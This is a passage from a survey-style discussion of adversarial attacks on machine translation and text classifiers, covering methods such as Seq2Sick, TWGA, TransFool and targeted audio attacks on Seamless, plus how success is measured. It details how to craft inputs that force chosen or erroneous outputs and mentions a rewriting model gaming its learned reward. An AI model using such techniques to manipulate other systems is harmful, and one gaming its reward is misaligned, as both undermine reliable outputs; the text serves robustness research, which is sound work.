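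Inserting three chosen words into a translation required changing almost half of an average input sentence. Cheng and colleagues write that turning the whole output into a particular sentence is harder, and that some sentences are impossible for such a model to produce. They conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their possible outputs almost unlimited. When they attacked a transformer that used word pieces, success at inserting one word was 17% lower.

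Some of the successful attacks do not cause translation errors. To get the German for "dog sits" into a translation, Seq2Sick changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The German word for "dog" is then correct, because the changed sentence contains "dog".

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, used a bilingual dictionary to count invalid successes in attacks on an English-to-Chinese transformer. Seq2Sick made a chosen word appear in the translation for 59% of sentences, but 44% of those successes were invalid because the attack had added the word's English equivalent to the source sentence. Excluding them lowers the success rate to about 33%. Another attack, which changes letters in the source sentence to remove a word from the translation, succeeded in 46% of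 cases, but 68% of those successes were invalid because it had altered the word whose translation was supposed to disappear. Excluding them lowers the success rate to about 15%.

### Removing a word while leaving it in the source

Wu and colleagues then set a stricter task. The attacker must remove a word's translation from the output without changing the word itself, and no other translation listed in the dictionary may appear in its place. Their attack for this task, TWGA, gets around discreteness differently. For each position, it keeps a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to these values and turns them into a smooth mixture of pieces, so the attacker can compute gradients and adjust the probabilities gradually. At the end, TWGA takes the most probable piece at each position and checks whether the resulting sentence works.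 If not, it draws new noise and tries again, up to 100 times.

| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, transformer | Word pieces changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 15% | 11% | 32% |
| Letter changes guided by the gradient | 34% | 34% | 5–7% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 58% | 47% | 14–15% |
| TWGA | 83% | 73% | 12% |

Discreteness makes the search harder, but the method also matters a great deal. Under the same rules, TWGA succeeded much more often than Seq2Sick while changing slightly less of the sentence. It still changed about one piece in eight, even though the target was only a single missing word.

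### Changing letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models that build each word's vector from its letters. Their attack could replace, insert or delete a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. They estimated the effect of each edit from the gradient, as for words. For a replacement, the estimate is the derivative of the loss with respect to the new letter minus the derivative with respect to the old one. They ruled out edits that produced another word in the vocabulary, because turning German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), for example, should change the translation.

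The gradient hardly helped when the attacker only wanted bad translations. The German-to-English translator normally had a BLEU score of about 32 out of 100. Using the gradient to insert one letter in every word lowered the score to 3.9, and inserting letters at random lowered it to 4.3. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare methods on such a brittle system.

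Removing a particular word from the translation was a better test. A successful removal took 1.5 to 1.9 letter edits on average when the gradient guided the edits, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 when the edits were random. For instance, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" removed a woman's name from the translation and left the rest unchanged.

The hardest goal was to replace one word of the translation with a chosen word. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search over altered sentences, keeping the best five at each step. Their first target was the word that the translator rated second most likely at that position. One attack changed "therapist" to "psychopath" by rewriting "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut". When the target was the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One of the few successes changed "competition" to "throwaway", but it turned "Wettbewerb"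 into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", from which few readers could recover the original word.

### TransFool and other later attacks

TransFool, like Seq2Sick, moves the embeddings along the gradient and then rounds them to real word pieces. It measures closeness with a language model's embeddings, which reflect similarity of meaning better than the translator's own. Each step moves every embedding, but most round back to the word piece they started from.

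Rounding can also make the search loop through sentences it has already tried. TransFool therefore continues from the rounded sentence only if that sentence is new, and otherwise from the unrounded vectors, so small steps can add up. In the two-dimensional example, eight steps of 0.3 still round back to "boat", but the ninth reaches "lawyer". Rounding no longer undoes every step, though the eventual jump from one word to another is no shorter.

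Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it at least halved the translation's BLEU score. TransFool succeeded on 58% to 74% of sentences across two transformer translators and three language pairs, by changing 8% to 14% of the word pieces. Seq2Sick, adapted to this goal, succeeded on 24% to 36%, and Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack succeeded on 27% to 39%. Making one example for English-to-French translation took 26 seconds, about as long as some image attacks.

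The attacks also transferred well. Those built with one translator's gradients succeeded against the other on 63% to 70% of sentences, but the attacker queried the second translator 23 to 36 times per sentence to see when its score had fallen far enough. Any sufficiently bad translation counted as a success, as with untargeted attacks on speech.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to insert chosen words into translations. It put the word for "war" into 99% of French translations and 84% of German ones, compared with 87% and 27% for Seq2Sick. In French, the success rate rose from 76% for the second most likely word to 86% for the hundredth, but the altered sentences became less similar to the originals. The word could appear anywhere in the translation, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues required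 it to replace a particular word and leave the rest intact. The attack could also add the English equivalent of the target word to the original sentence, so some of these successes may be correct translations.

*NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) reduces the search to a single position. It looks for one word that makes the translator omit an added sentence when placed before it. Because the attack inserts a word, it also doesn't need to replace any existing word with a similar one.

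An attack on text can work without the translator's gradients. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked Google, Baidu and Ali Translate. Their method groups a small sample of texts by meaning and trains a classifier to recognise the groups. It then replaces words with synonyms that shift the classifier's prediction towards the group furthest from the original text. With one query per text, this lowered BLEU by 23% to 57%, depending on the service and language.

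### Evidence that translators resist attacks

Burnyshev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how much an attack changed the English source with how much it changed the Russian translation. They argue that if both change by the same amount, the translator is faithfully translating a damaged sentence. For most attacks, the two changes were roughly proportional.

At its best setting, the gradient attack left the translations 0.13 less similar than the sources on the chrF scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Scrambling letters at random produced a gap of 0.25. The translator mostly copied out scrambled text such as "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa". On a measure that compares meaning, the gradient attack produced no such gap, and scrambling produced one of only 0.06.

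These results conflict less with TransFool's than the titles suggest. TransFool lowered BLEU by 53% to 74% on average but chrF by only 22% to 31%. One wrong word can break up to four of the four-word sequences that BLEU counts, while most of the character sequences that chrF counts still match. A halved BLEU score therefore doesn't mean that half of the translation is wrong. Burnyshev and colleagues' results may also reflect weak attacks, since random scrambling beat their gradient method.

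### Speech translation as a test

Speech translation helps test whether discrete input is the main obstacle, because it also produces a translated sentence but takes continuous audio as input. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked Seamless, Meta's family of models that translate speech directly into text or speech in another language. They had full access to the models and chose five short target sentences, including "Are you insane?" and "Don't waste my time anymore." They tried each target on 12 recordings in six languages, for a total of 60 attempts per setting.

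The attack minimises the cross-entropy for the target sentence, while keeping the perturbation within a strength limit ε and between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. If audio samples run from −1 to 1, as they usually do, ε = 0.01 allows changes of 1% of the maximum amplitude. An attempt succeeded if the English translation was close enough in meaning to the target on two automatic scores. PESQ estimates how listeners would rate speech quality, on a scale from about 1 to 4.5.

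| Strength ε | Successes, largest model | Range over four models | PESQ, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 55–60 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 52 of 60 | 49–57 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 32 of 60 | 25–44 | 2.4 |

The perturbations seem to act on a representation of meaning that the languages share. At ε = 0.1, perturbations optimised only for English produced the target meaning in Spanish 22 times out of 60. When Liu and colleagues optimised them for English, Mandarin, German and French together, the Spanish figure rose to 55.

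Liu and colleagues also generated music that the model translated as a sentence they had chosen. This worked in nine of ten cases for English, and in 31 of 60 when they played the music through a loudspeaker into a microphone. The music needs no norm bound because there is no original recording for it to resemble.

In these experiments, the attacker controlled the meaning of a whole short sentence, while Seq2Sick had trouble inserting three words. So the almost unlimited set of possible outputs can't be the only reason text translators are hard to control. This supports the explanation that discrete input makes them hard to control, as does the fact that rounding at the end failed in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

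However, this comparison has several problems. Even a short recording gives the attacker thousands of numbers to adjust, whereas a sentence has perhaps 20 words, so the number of inputs could matter as much as their continuity. Liu and colleagues also accepted paraphrases of their short targets, while the attacks on text needed particular words. Nor were the perturbations small. The perturbed audio had a PESQ of 1.4, which means poor sound, although Liu and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible. Random noise of the same strength scored about the same. At the quietest level, the PESQ was still only 2.4, and the attack on the largest model succeeded about half the time.

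Seamless is also newer and much larger than the translators that Cheng and colleagues attacked. Because it accepts both speech and written text, researchers could remove this difference by attacking it through both inputs with the same target sentences. They could also perturb the word embeddings directly and measure how much the attack's success rate drops after rounding them to real words, which would separate the effect of continuity from that of the number of input values.

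## Telling a mistranslation from a change of meaning

A translation ought to change when the source sentence does. Many reported attacks on translators ignore this. They count as successful when the new translation scores much worse than the old one against the same human reference. The reasoning behind that verdict is:

- The translation of the altered sentence is far from the reference.
- The reference, which a person wrote for the original sentence, is also a correct translation of the altered one.
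- A translation that is far from a correct one is bad.
- Therefore the translator has mistranslated the altered sentence.

Michel and colleagues give a case in which distance from the reference translation is not evidence of a mistranslation. An attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", and the translator correctly outputs the French for "he's very friendly". The output is far from the reference only because the reference is a translation of the original sentence.

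The second premise, that the correct output stays the same, nearly always holds for images, because changing each pixel by two brightness levels doesn't turn a panda into a gibbon. It can fail for a sentence when a single word is changed, because that can change the sentence's meaning.

Scoring against the old reference can also hide real errors. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a case that a user reported to Google in October 2020. Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence for "John Biden just win the election" and for the version with "lost" in place of "win". The second translation has the wrong winner, but it matches the old reference as well as before, so the attack would count as a failure.

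### Comparing the damage on both sides

Michel and colleagues proposed measuring how much an attack changes the source as well as the translation. Let x be the original sentence, x̂ the altered one and y the reference, and let M(x) and M(x̂) be the two translations. With a similarity score s that runs from 0 to 1, the relative fall in the target score is

d = max(0, [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x̂))] / s(y, M(x)))

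and the attack's success is

S = s(x, x̂) + d

If S is above 1, then d is greater than 1 − s(x, x̂), which means the translation has lost more than the source has. Suppose replacing "adversarial" with "friendly" leaves a source similarity of 0.5. A faithful translator's score should then fall by about half, giving S ≈ 1. An attack must push S above 1 to show a fault in the translator.

Michel and colleagues measure the fall in translation score as a proportion of the original score because some languages are easier to translate than others. A loss of 11 chrF points is 19% of the score for one of their French-to-English models but 24% for the matching Czech-to-English one. They recommend reporting source similarity and the relative fall separately, and using their sum only when a single number is necessary.

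The gradient attack had three versions, each of which changed three words per sentence. The first could replace a word with any other in the vocabulary, and the second only with one of the word's ten nearest neighbours. The third swapped two adjacent letters inside a word, or repeated the final letter if no swap would work. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the three versions changed the first word to "construisant" ("building"), "interrogez" ("interrogate") and the typo "Puorquoi". The table gives the chrF results for an LSTM that translates French into English word by word.

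| Allowed change | Source similarity | Relative fall in target score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Of the three attacks, the unrestricted one lowered the target score the most. But it damaged the source just as much, as one would expect if the translator were faithfully translating altered sentences. Restricting the attack to neighbouring words kept the source more similar but weakened the attack even more. Only swapping letters clearly damaged the translation more than the source.

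The pattern holds across all twelve combinations of language and model that Michel and colleagues tried. Success ranged from 1.03 to 1.10 for attacks that swapped letters, from 0.93 to 1.01 for attacks that could substitute any word, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for attacks that could substitute only neighbouring words.

Part of the advantage of swapping letters is specific to older models. The attack used only misspellings that were not in the model's vocabulary, and a word-based translator replaces all such words with the same "unknown" symbol. This removes the word from the model's input, though a reader can still recognise it. Success in French was slightly lower, at 1.08, against an LSTM that uses word pieces.

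*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) mentions later attacks that replace characters with lookalikes that have a different encoding, so a reader can't tell the altered sentence from the original. For these attacks, the second premise is as safe as it is for images.

### How far the scores can be trusted

All of this depends on whether chrF measures meaning. To test that, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, and both sentences well formed). People also rated 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows how closely the automatic scores chrF, BLEU and METEOR correlate with these ratings. METEOR, unlike BLEU, gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word.

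| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources with swapped letters only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

The best score, chrF, is still a rough guide. Its correlation of 0.586 with the ratings of French sentences means that it accounts for about 34% of the variation in those ratings (0.586 squared), compared with 17% for BLEU. Scores with correlations like these can be used to compare averages over thousands of sentences, but not to determine whether a single sentence has kept its meaning.

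Even averages are reliable only if the score's errors don't favour one kind of attack. chrF may favour swapped letters because it rewards shared character sequences, as Michel and colleagues acknowledge. When measured by METEOR, substituting neighbouring words preserved the meaning of Czech and German sources better than swapping letters did, though not of French ones. chrF is also least reliable on the attack that passed the test, where it accounts for only 15% of the variation.

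One of the paper's examples shows how both terms of the sum can be misleading. The French for "It was in July 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader can correct. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. Source similarity was only 0.54, because two typos affect a large share of such a short sentence. The target score didn't fall, because the reference happened to begin with "This is". The sum is therefore 0.54, and the attack counts as a failure even though it preserved the source's meaning and caused a translation error.

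The measure worked as intended on another sentence, a French one about lawsuits. Three typos reduced the whole translation to "de plus". The source similarity was 0.81 and the fall was 0.84, for a total of 1.65.

### Evidence from training

Michel and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a similarity score for the source. They trained translation models on altered sentences paired with the original references. This should do little harm if the alterations preserve the meaning, because the references are still correct, but if they change the meaning, the model learns from wrong translations. The table shows the results for word-based LSTMs trained only on altered sentences.

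| Training sentences | chrF on clean French | chrF on clean German | chrF on clean Czech | Relative fall under letter swaps, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.67 | 49.30 | 44.21 | 23.6% |
| Any word replaced | 53.39 | 46.15 | 41.38 | 25.7% |
| Letters swapped | 55.60 | 48.85 | 43.74 | 15.7% |

Training on unrestricted replacements lowered the clean scores by two to three points and gave no protection against letter swaps. Training on letter swaps lowered them by at most half a point and reduced the damage from that attack by a third. Most of the harm from unrestricted replacements disappeared when unaltered sentences were given half of the weight in training.

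These models treat a misspelled word as unknown, so a letter swap in the training data only removes information, whereas a wrong word adds false information. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unrestricted replacements change the correct translation, but it doesn't show that the model still receives the whole meaning of a sentence with a typo.

### When the unwanted word is correct

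Targeted attacks can have the same problem. The word the attacker wants may appear in the translation only because the attacker added its equivalent to the source text, as Wu and colleagues found in many of Seq2Sick's successes.

It is hard to make a chosen word appear in a translation without changing the meaning of the source sentence. An adapted version of TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, succeeded in only 0.85% of attempts, and random replacement never succeeded.

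Wu and colleagues checked the source sentences and found that removing a word from a translation is much harder than it first appeared, because the word's equivalent has often been removed from the source too. Replacing 30% of the word pieces at random made the chosen word disappear from the translation 54% of the time, more often than Targeted Flips, an attack designed for the purpose. In 64% of these cases the equivalent had also gone from the source, and excluding them lowers the rate to 19%. The same correction lowers the adapted TextFooler's rate from 85% to 33%.

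Their stricter task, in which the attacker may not change the word whose translation should disappear, gives similar figures for these two methods, 11% and 33%. Targeted Flips, which replaces word pieces, scores 34% on the stricter task, higher than its corrected score of 15%. Perhaps forbidding the easy edit makes the search find edits that really mislead the translator. The comparison is only approximate, because the stricter test used up to three words per sentence and only words that the translator had originally translated correctly.

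The check against a bilingual dictionary matters for words with several meanings. "Working" has one Chinese translation for having a job and another for having an effect, and changing the words around it can make either correct. If the translator only switches between these two, the attack has failed. The check can still flag a good translation as an error, because a translator may choose a good word that the dictionary lacks, or express the idea without a separate word.

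Wu and colleagues also require the altered sentence to be meaningful, since a word in a meaningless sentence has no definite translation. People rated 100 altered sentences from each attack. The raters judged 34% of the sentences from TWGA, the paper's own attack, to be meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. For Seq2Sick, the shares were 21%, 63% and 16%. TWGA's 73% success rate against the transformer would therefore be much lower if only clearly meaningful sentences counted.

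The test needs a dictionary but no reference translations, so Wu and colleagues could repeat it on about 54,000 examples from web pages. TWGA succeeded on 58% of them, the adapted Seq2Sick on 42% and random replacement on 8%.

### Translating there and back

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that an altered sentence keep the original meaning. They argue that the altered sentence has no reference translation and that the original's reference can't replace it. In one of their Chinese examples, "high and new technologies" promote development in the source sentence, and "high-level leadership" promotes growth in the altered one. The system translates both changes correctly, but its BLEU score against the original reference falls from 39.2 to 2.9 out of 100.

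Their alternative is round-trip translation. The translator under attack, f, translates a sentence into the other language, and a second translator, g, translates the result back. The adversarial effect is

E = BLEU(x, g(f(x))) − BLEU(x̂, g(f(x̂)))

The first term measures how well round-trip translation preserves the original sentence, and the second measures the same for the altered sentence. "He's very friendly" should come back unchanged, so a correct translation of an altered sentence no longer counts as an error. The sentence in which Biden lost would come back as one in which he won, which reveals the mistranslation.

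Their attack replaces 20% of the words with neighbours of the same grammatical kind, chosen to make E as large as possible. For a Chinese-to-English transformer, the altered sentences lost 96% of the original round-trip score on average, compared with 49% when neighbours were substituted at random. Sentences altered to attack this transformer also lowered the round-trip BLEU of two online services, from 41.8 to 17.3 for Baidu and from 38.2 to 14.7 for Bing.

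The size of these effects depends on the second translator, which Zhang and colleagues call an oracle. For Chinese, they fine-tuned it on the same test sets that they attacked, so it had been trained on the original sentences but not on the altered ones. This may account for part of the difference. For German and Russian, they used earlier years' test sets instead, and the loss was still 92%.

BLEU can also give the same score to a change of meaning and a harmless synonym. If "John Biden just lost the election" comes back with "won" in place of "lost", the change breaks all three four-word sequences, so BLEU without smoothing is zero. Replacing "lost" with a harmless synonym would also give zero.

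A good round-trip translation doesn't guarantee that the first translation was good. Burnyshev and colleagues' translator mostly copied scrambled words into its output. If the second translator copied them back, the sentence would return intact even though those words were never translated.

### Which of the two translators failed?

When a sentence is translated into another language and back, an error in the result may have occurred in either direction. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang et al., 2022) gives an example in which the attacker replaces the Chinese word for "huge" with the one for "light". The forward translation is good but the translation back into Chinese is poor, so relying on a single round trip would wrongly attribute the error to the forward translator.

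Their remedy is a second round trip that starts in the target language. Let ŷ = f(x̂) be the translation of the altered sentence. They compute two relative losses:

d₁ = [BLEU(x, g(f(x))) − BLEU(x̂, g(f(x̂)))] / BLEU(x, g(f(x)))

d₂ = [BLEU(y, f(g(y))) − BLEU(ŷ, f(g(ŷ)))] / BLEU(y, f(g(y)))

An altered sentence counts as adversarial if d₁ is above a threshold β and d₂ is below a threshold γ. A low d₂ means that ŷ is largely preserved on its own trip through the second translator. That translator can evidently handle ŷ, so the damage in the first trip must have come from f.

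The extra test removed 11% of the candidates for English to French, 13% for English to German and 23% for Chinese to English. Adding the remaining French examples to the ordinary training data raised BLEU on real, error-filled web text from 35.0 to 36.4, while adding the unfiltered examples raised it to 35.7. This suggests at least some of the discarded examples were useless for training.

The second round trip also passes through f, so it doesn't completely separate the two translators' errors. If f fails on the way back to the target language, d₂ is high and the test discards a genuine adversarial example. Lai and colleagues say this happens in a small number of cases.

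The choice of threshold matters at least as much. With β set to 0.01 for Chinese, a loss of just over 1% was enough to pass the first test, and nearly 99% of the training sentences yielded an example that passed. For German, with β at 0.5, the figure was 46%. A count of adversarial examples found this way is therefore little use for judging a translator unless the threshold is known.

When Lai and colleagues made training data, they changed the reference along with the source. If the attack turned "support" into "oppose" in Chinese, a language model filled in "oppose" in the matching place in the English reference. This supplies the missing reference, but the new reference is only as reliable as the model that wrote it.

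### Learned judges of meaning

Newer metrics can score a translation against the altered sentence itself. CometKiwi, for example, is a neural network that predicts the quality of a translation from the source text and the translation, without a reference. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports that CometKiwi's scores for literary passages correlate strongly with how well their meaning survives round-trip translation, so the two methods tend to agree, at least on that kind of text.

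A metric can also help check whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewrites sentences to make them easier to translate. It then scores each new translation against the rewritten source, to measure how well the rewrite translates, and against the original reference, to check whether the intended meaning survived. A poor match with the reference could mean either that the rewrite changed the meaning or that the translator made an error. Both are unwelcome to someone who wants better translations, but the method can't help validate an attack because it doesn't separate them.

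Similarity between sentence vectors is a weak measure of shared meaning, since opposites often occur in the same contexts. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), which tests how misleading information affects translation by language models, therefore also measures how often two statements contradict each other. When a model was told to write the opposite of a given meaning, the automatic check found a contradiction in 63% to 87% of cases across eight language pairs. In the rest, either the model failed to write an opposite or the check failed to detect it, so a language model's judgment of meaning also needs checking.

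Two attacks from 2026 use learned judges so that they don't have to strictly preserve the original text's meaning. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) doesn't try to preserve it at all. It follows the gradient of Sentinel, a network that estimates from the source alone how hard a text is to translate, and then uses a language model to make the result more fluent. This turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

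The quality score from xCOMET, another learned metric, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on average across five languages and three translators. It fell by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.13 for NLLB, the weakest of the three, so the method affects stronger systems too. Some of the errors are clear. For example, NLLB translated "a sorry investment" into Spanish that means an investment that initially seemed like a failure.

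The human ratings are less convincing. Thirteen people rated NLLB's translations of 25 texts, and the average rating fell only from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error. Part of the fall in the automatic scores may therefore reflect how the metrics score unusual sentences. It's hard to say, for example, what a correct translation of "it was my cable to assist you today" would be.

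In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) check only loosely whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. They trained a language model to rewrite English texts and rewarded it when CometKiwi rated the Italian translation of the rewrite lower than the translation of the original. The model also earned a fixed reward if the sentence vectors of the rewrite and the original had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. In an earlier version, this reward increased with similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits and its training collapsed sooner.

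The loose check allows rewrites that change the meaning. One source text described "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people". The rewrite has "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is about mixing with ordinary people instead of selling to them. CometKiwi compares each translation with its own source, so this change alone doesn't count as a translation error.

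An attack that optimises a learned judge's score can also exploit the judge's faults. As training continued, the rewriting model increasingly repeated phrases that earned high rewards, until "high high" occurred 1,965 times in its rewrites. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used a version from before this collapse. They also had ten native German speakers rate translations into German, a language not used in the training. On a scale from 1 to 100, translation quality fell from 56.5 for the original texts to 41.3 for the rewrites, so in this case optimising the judge's score did produce real errors.

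## Why altered sentences read as unnatural

A sentence can keep its meaning after an attack and still look wrong to a reader. The usual signs are a word in the wrong form, words that don't go together, errors in grammatical agreement, a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and scrambled letters. Each results from how the attack chooses its edits.

### How one word gives the edit away

Morris and colleagues show several film reviews that TextFooler altered to change a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. One review said that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

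"Motorbike" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "ride". TextFooler compares words by their embeddings, and its table has only one vector per word, so "ride" has the same vector whether it means a vehicle or an experience. "Sappy" replaced "romantic" because embedding tables place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and reviewers use both words in the same places, though "romantic" is praise and "sappy" is criticism. Antonyms had been pushed apart in TextFooler's table, but the attack accepted any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, a loose limit. A reader might well find the new sentence less positive, as the classifier rated it.

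Another review, "A grating, emaciated flick", became "A grates, lanky flick". Forms of the same word also occur in similar contexts, so "grates" lies close to "grating". The attack replaces one word at a time and leaves the others alone, so "a" stands before what looks like a plural noun. "Lanky" means thin, but English speakers use it to describe people, not films.

Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or GeneticAttack, and on the originals. Some errors that people rarely make were common in the altered texts.

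| Error | In the originals | In the altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after "can't" and similar words | 25 | 328 | "can't compares" |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |

Attacks on translation models have the same weakness if their objective has no term for fluency. For example, the gradient-guided search for replacement words ranks candidates only by how much they are expected to raise the model's loss. Attacks on letters misspell words to break them into unfamiliar pieces, and the text looks worse with each letter changed.

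### What stricter rules cost the attacker

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules without changing its search method. They required each replacement word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the altered sentence's vector to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original sentence's. They chose these thresholds by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. They also rejected any sentence in which the grammar checker found new errors.

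The table shows the attack's success rate on three collections of reviews. The last three columns show the results without one of the new rules.

| Reviews | Original rules | All strict rules | Without the word rule | Without the sentence rule | Without the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
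| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

Most of the attack's success had come from words that were not close synonyms. The grammar check made little difference, perhaps because the other two rules had already excluded most of the bad candidates. A more thorough search didn't help much. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict rules, and it needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

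People agreed more strongly that the surviving examples kept the original meaning, rating them about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from between 3.1 and 3.4. Morris and colleagues also showed people a mix of real and altered Rotten Tomatoes sentences and asked which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2% of the time for the original TextFooler and 58.8% for the strict version, where guessing gives 50%. One surviving edit changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which changed the classification from negative to positive.

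### Whether readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study of how often readers spot such edits. They recruited 378 adults and tested nine attacks that replace words, including TextFooler. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and every altered one had fooled a sentiment classifier. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and in random order. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

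| Text | Judged computer-altered | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21% | 89% | – |
| All nine attacks | 60% | 72% | 2.1 |
| FGA, a faster GeneticAttack | 47% | 84% | 2.7 |
| TextFooler | 62% | 86% | 2.5 |
| BAE | 51% | 55% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 56% | 55% | 1.7 |
| PSO | 69% | 64% | 2.0 |

Reviews altered by each attack aroused more than twice as much suspicion as unaltered reviews. In the texts they suspected, people found 45% of the replaced words, or 52% when they knew how many to look for. The questionnaire began by explaining that a program had replaced words in some texts, so readers without this warning would probably notice less.

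BAE and CLARE choose replacements with a language model that fills gaps in a sentence based on context. Their texts were among the less suspicious, but people labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. A word that fits the context may still reverse the meaning, as when "awful" replaces "great" in "the food was great", so fluency alone isn't enough to make a good adversarial example.

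People were more suspicious of texts with more words replaced. This may have helped FGA, which could replace at most 20% of the words, while most of the other attacks could replace up to 40%. People also suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear.

Grammar errors may make a text suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that they do not. In their study, people reported more errors in the texts they took for human writing, but this result may come from a coding mistake. Participants answered whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the finding reverses, and people suspected 73% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 45% of those they thought grammatical. Such a mistake would also explain why CLARE has the most errors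 of any attack when people see its texts alone, but the fewest added errors when they see the originals too.

Both studies concern classifiers of English text, mostly reviews, so their success rates don't measure how well attacks on translators work. The faults do carry over, because attacks on translators such as Seq2Sick also replace words one by one according to their embeddings. Preserving the correct output is harder in translation, because changing any detail of a sentence changes its correct translation, while a review can lose a detail of the plot and still be positive. But an attacker who wants any error at all only needs the translator to get one detail wrong.

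### Typos and grammar errors that translators tolerate

An attacker has reason to introduce a visible mistake only if it misleads the model. The letter swaps that badly harmed translation models in 2019 have since lost much of their effect. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, put random typos into 10% to 100% of the words in a test set and measured how fast translation quality fell. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores a translation against the source and a reference translation, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

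The study compared OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one language pair, with three larger systems. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, Tower is a language model trained further for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model. On clean English-to-French text, all four scored between 87.7 and 88.8. The table gives the estimated number of points each would lose if every word contained a typo.

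| Typo | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 71 | 22 | 19 | 4 |
| A letter missing | 64 | 22 | 19 | 7 |
| A letter doubled | 47 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A neighbouring key | 73 | 25 | 27 | 8 |

GPT-3.5, now several generations old, translated text with a swap in every word almost as well as clean text. On Korean text with swaps, however, it lost 21 points, only slightly fewer than NLLB's 23. None of the open models used a technique designed for robustness, and Peters and Martins could not say what made some of them robust. Size and the number of languages are not enough, since M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, suffered nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size did not. The way a model splits words may contribute. Typos on neighbouring keys raised the average number of pieces per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for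 OPUS, but only from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB.

These typos were random, and an attacker who picked the most harmful ones would do more damage than the experiment measured. The result still means that an attacker can no longer count on just any misspelling to make a word unreadable to the translation system.

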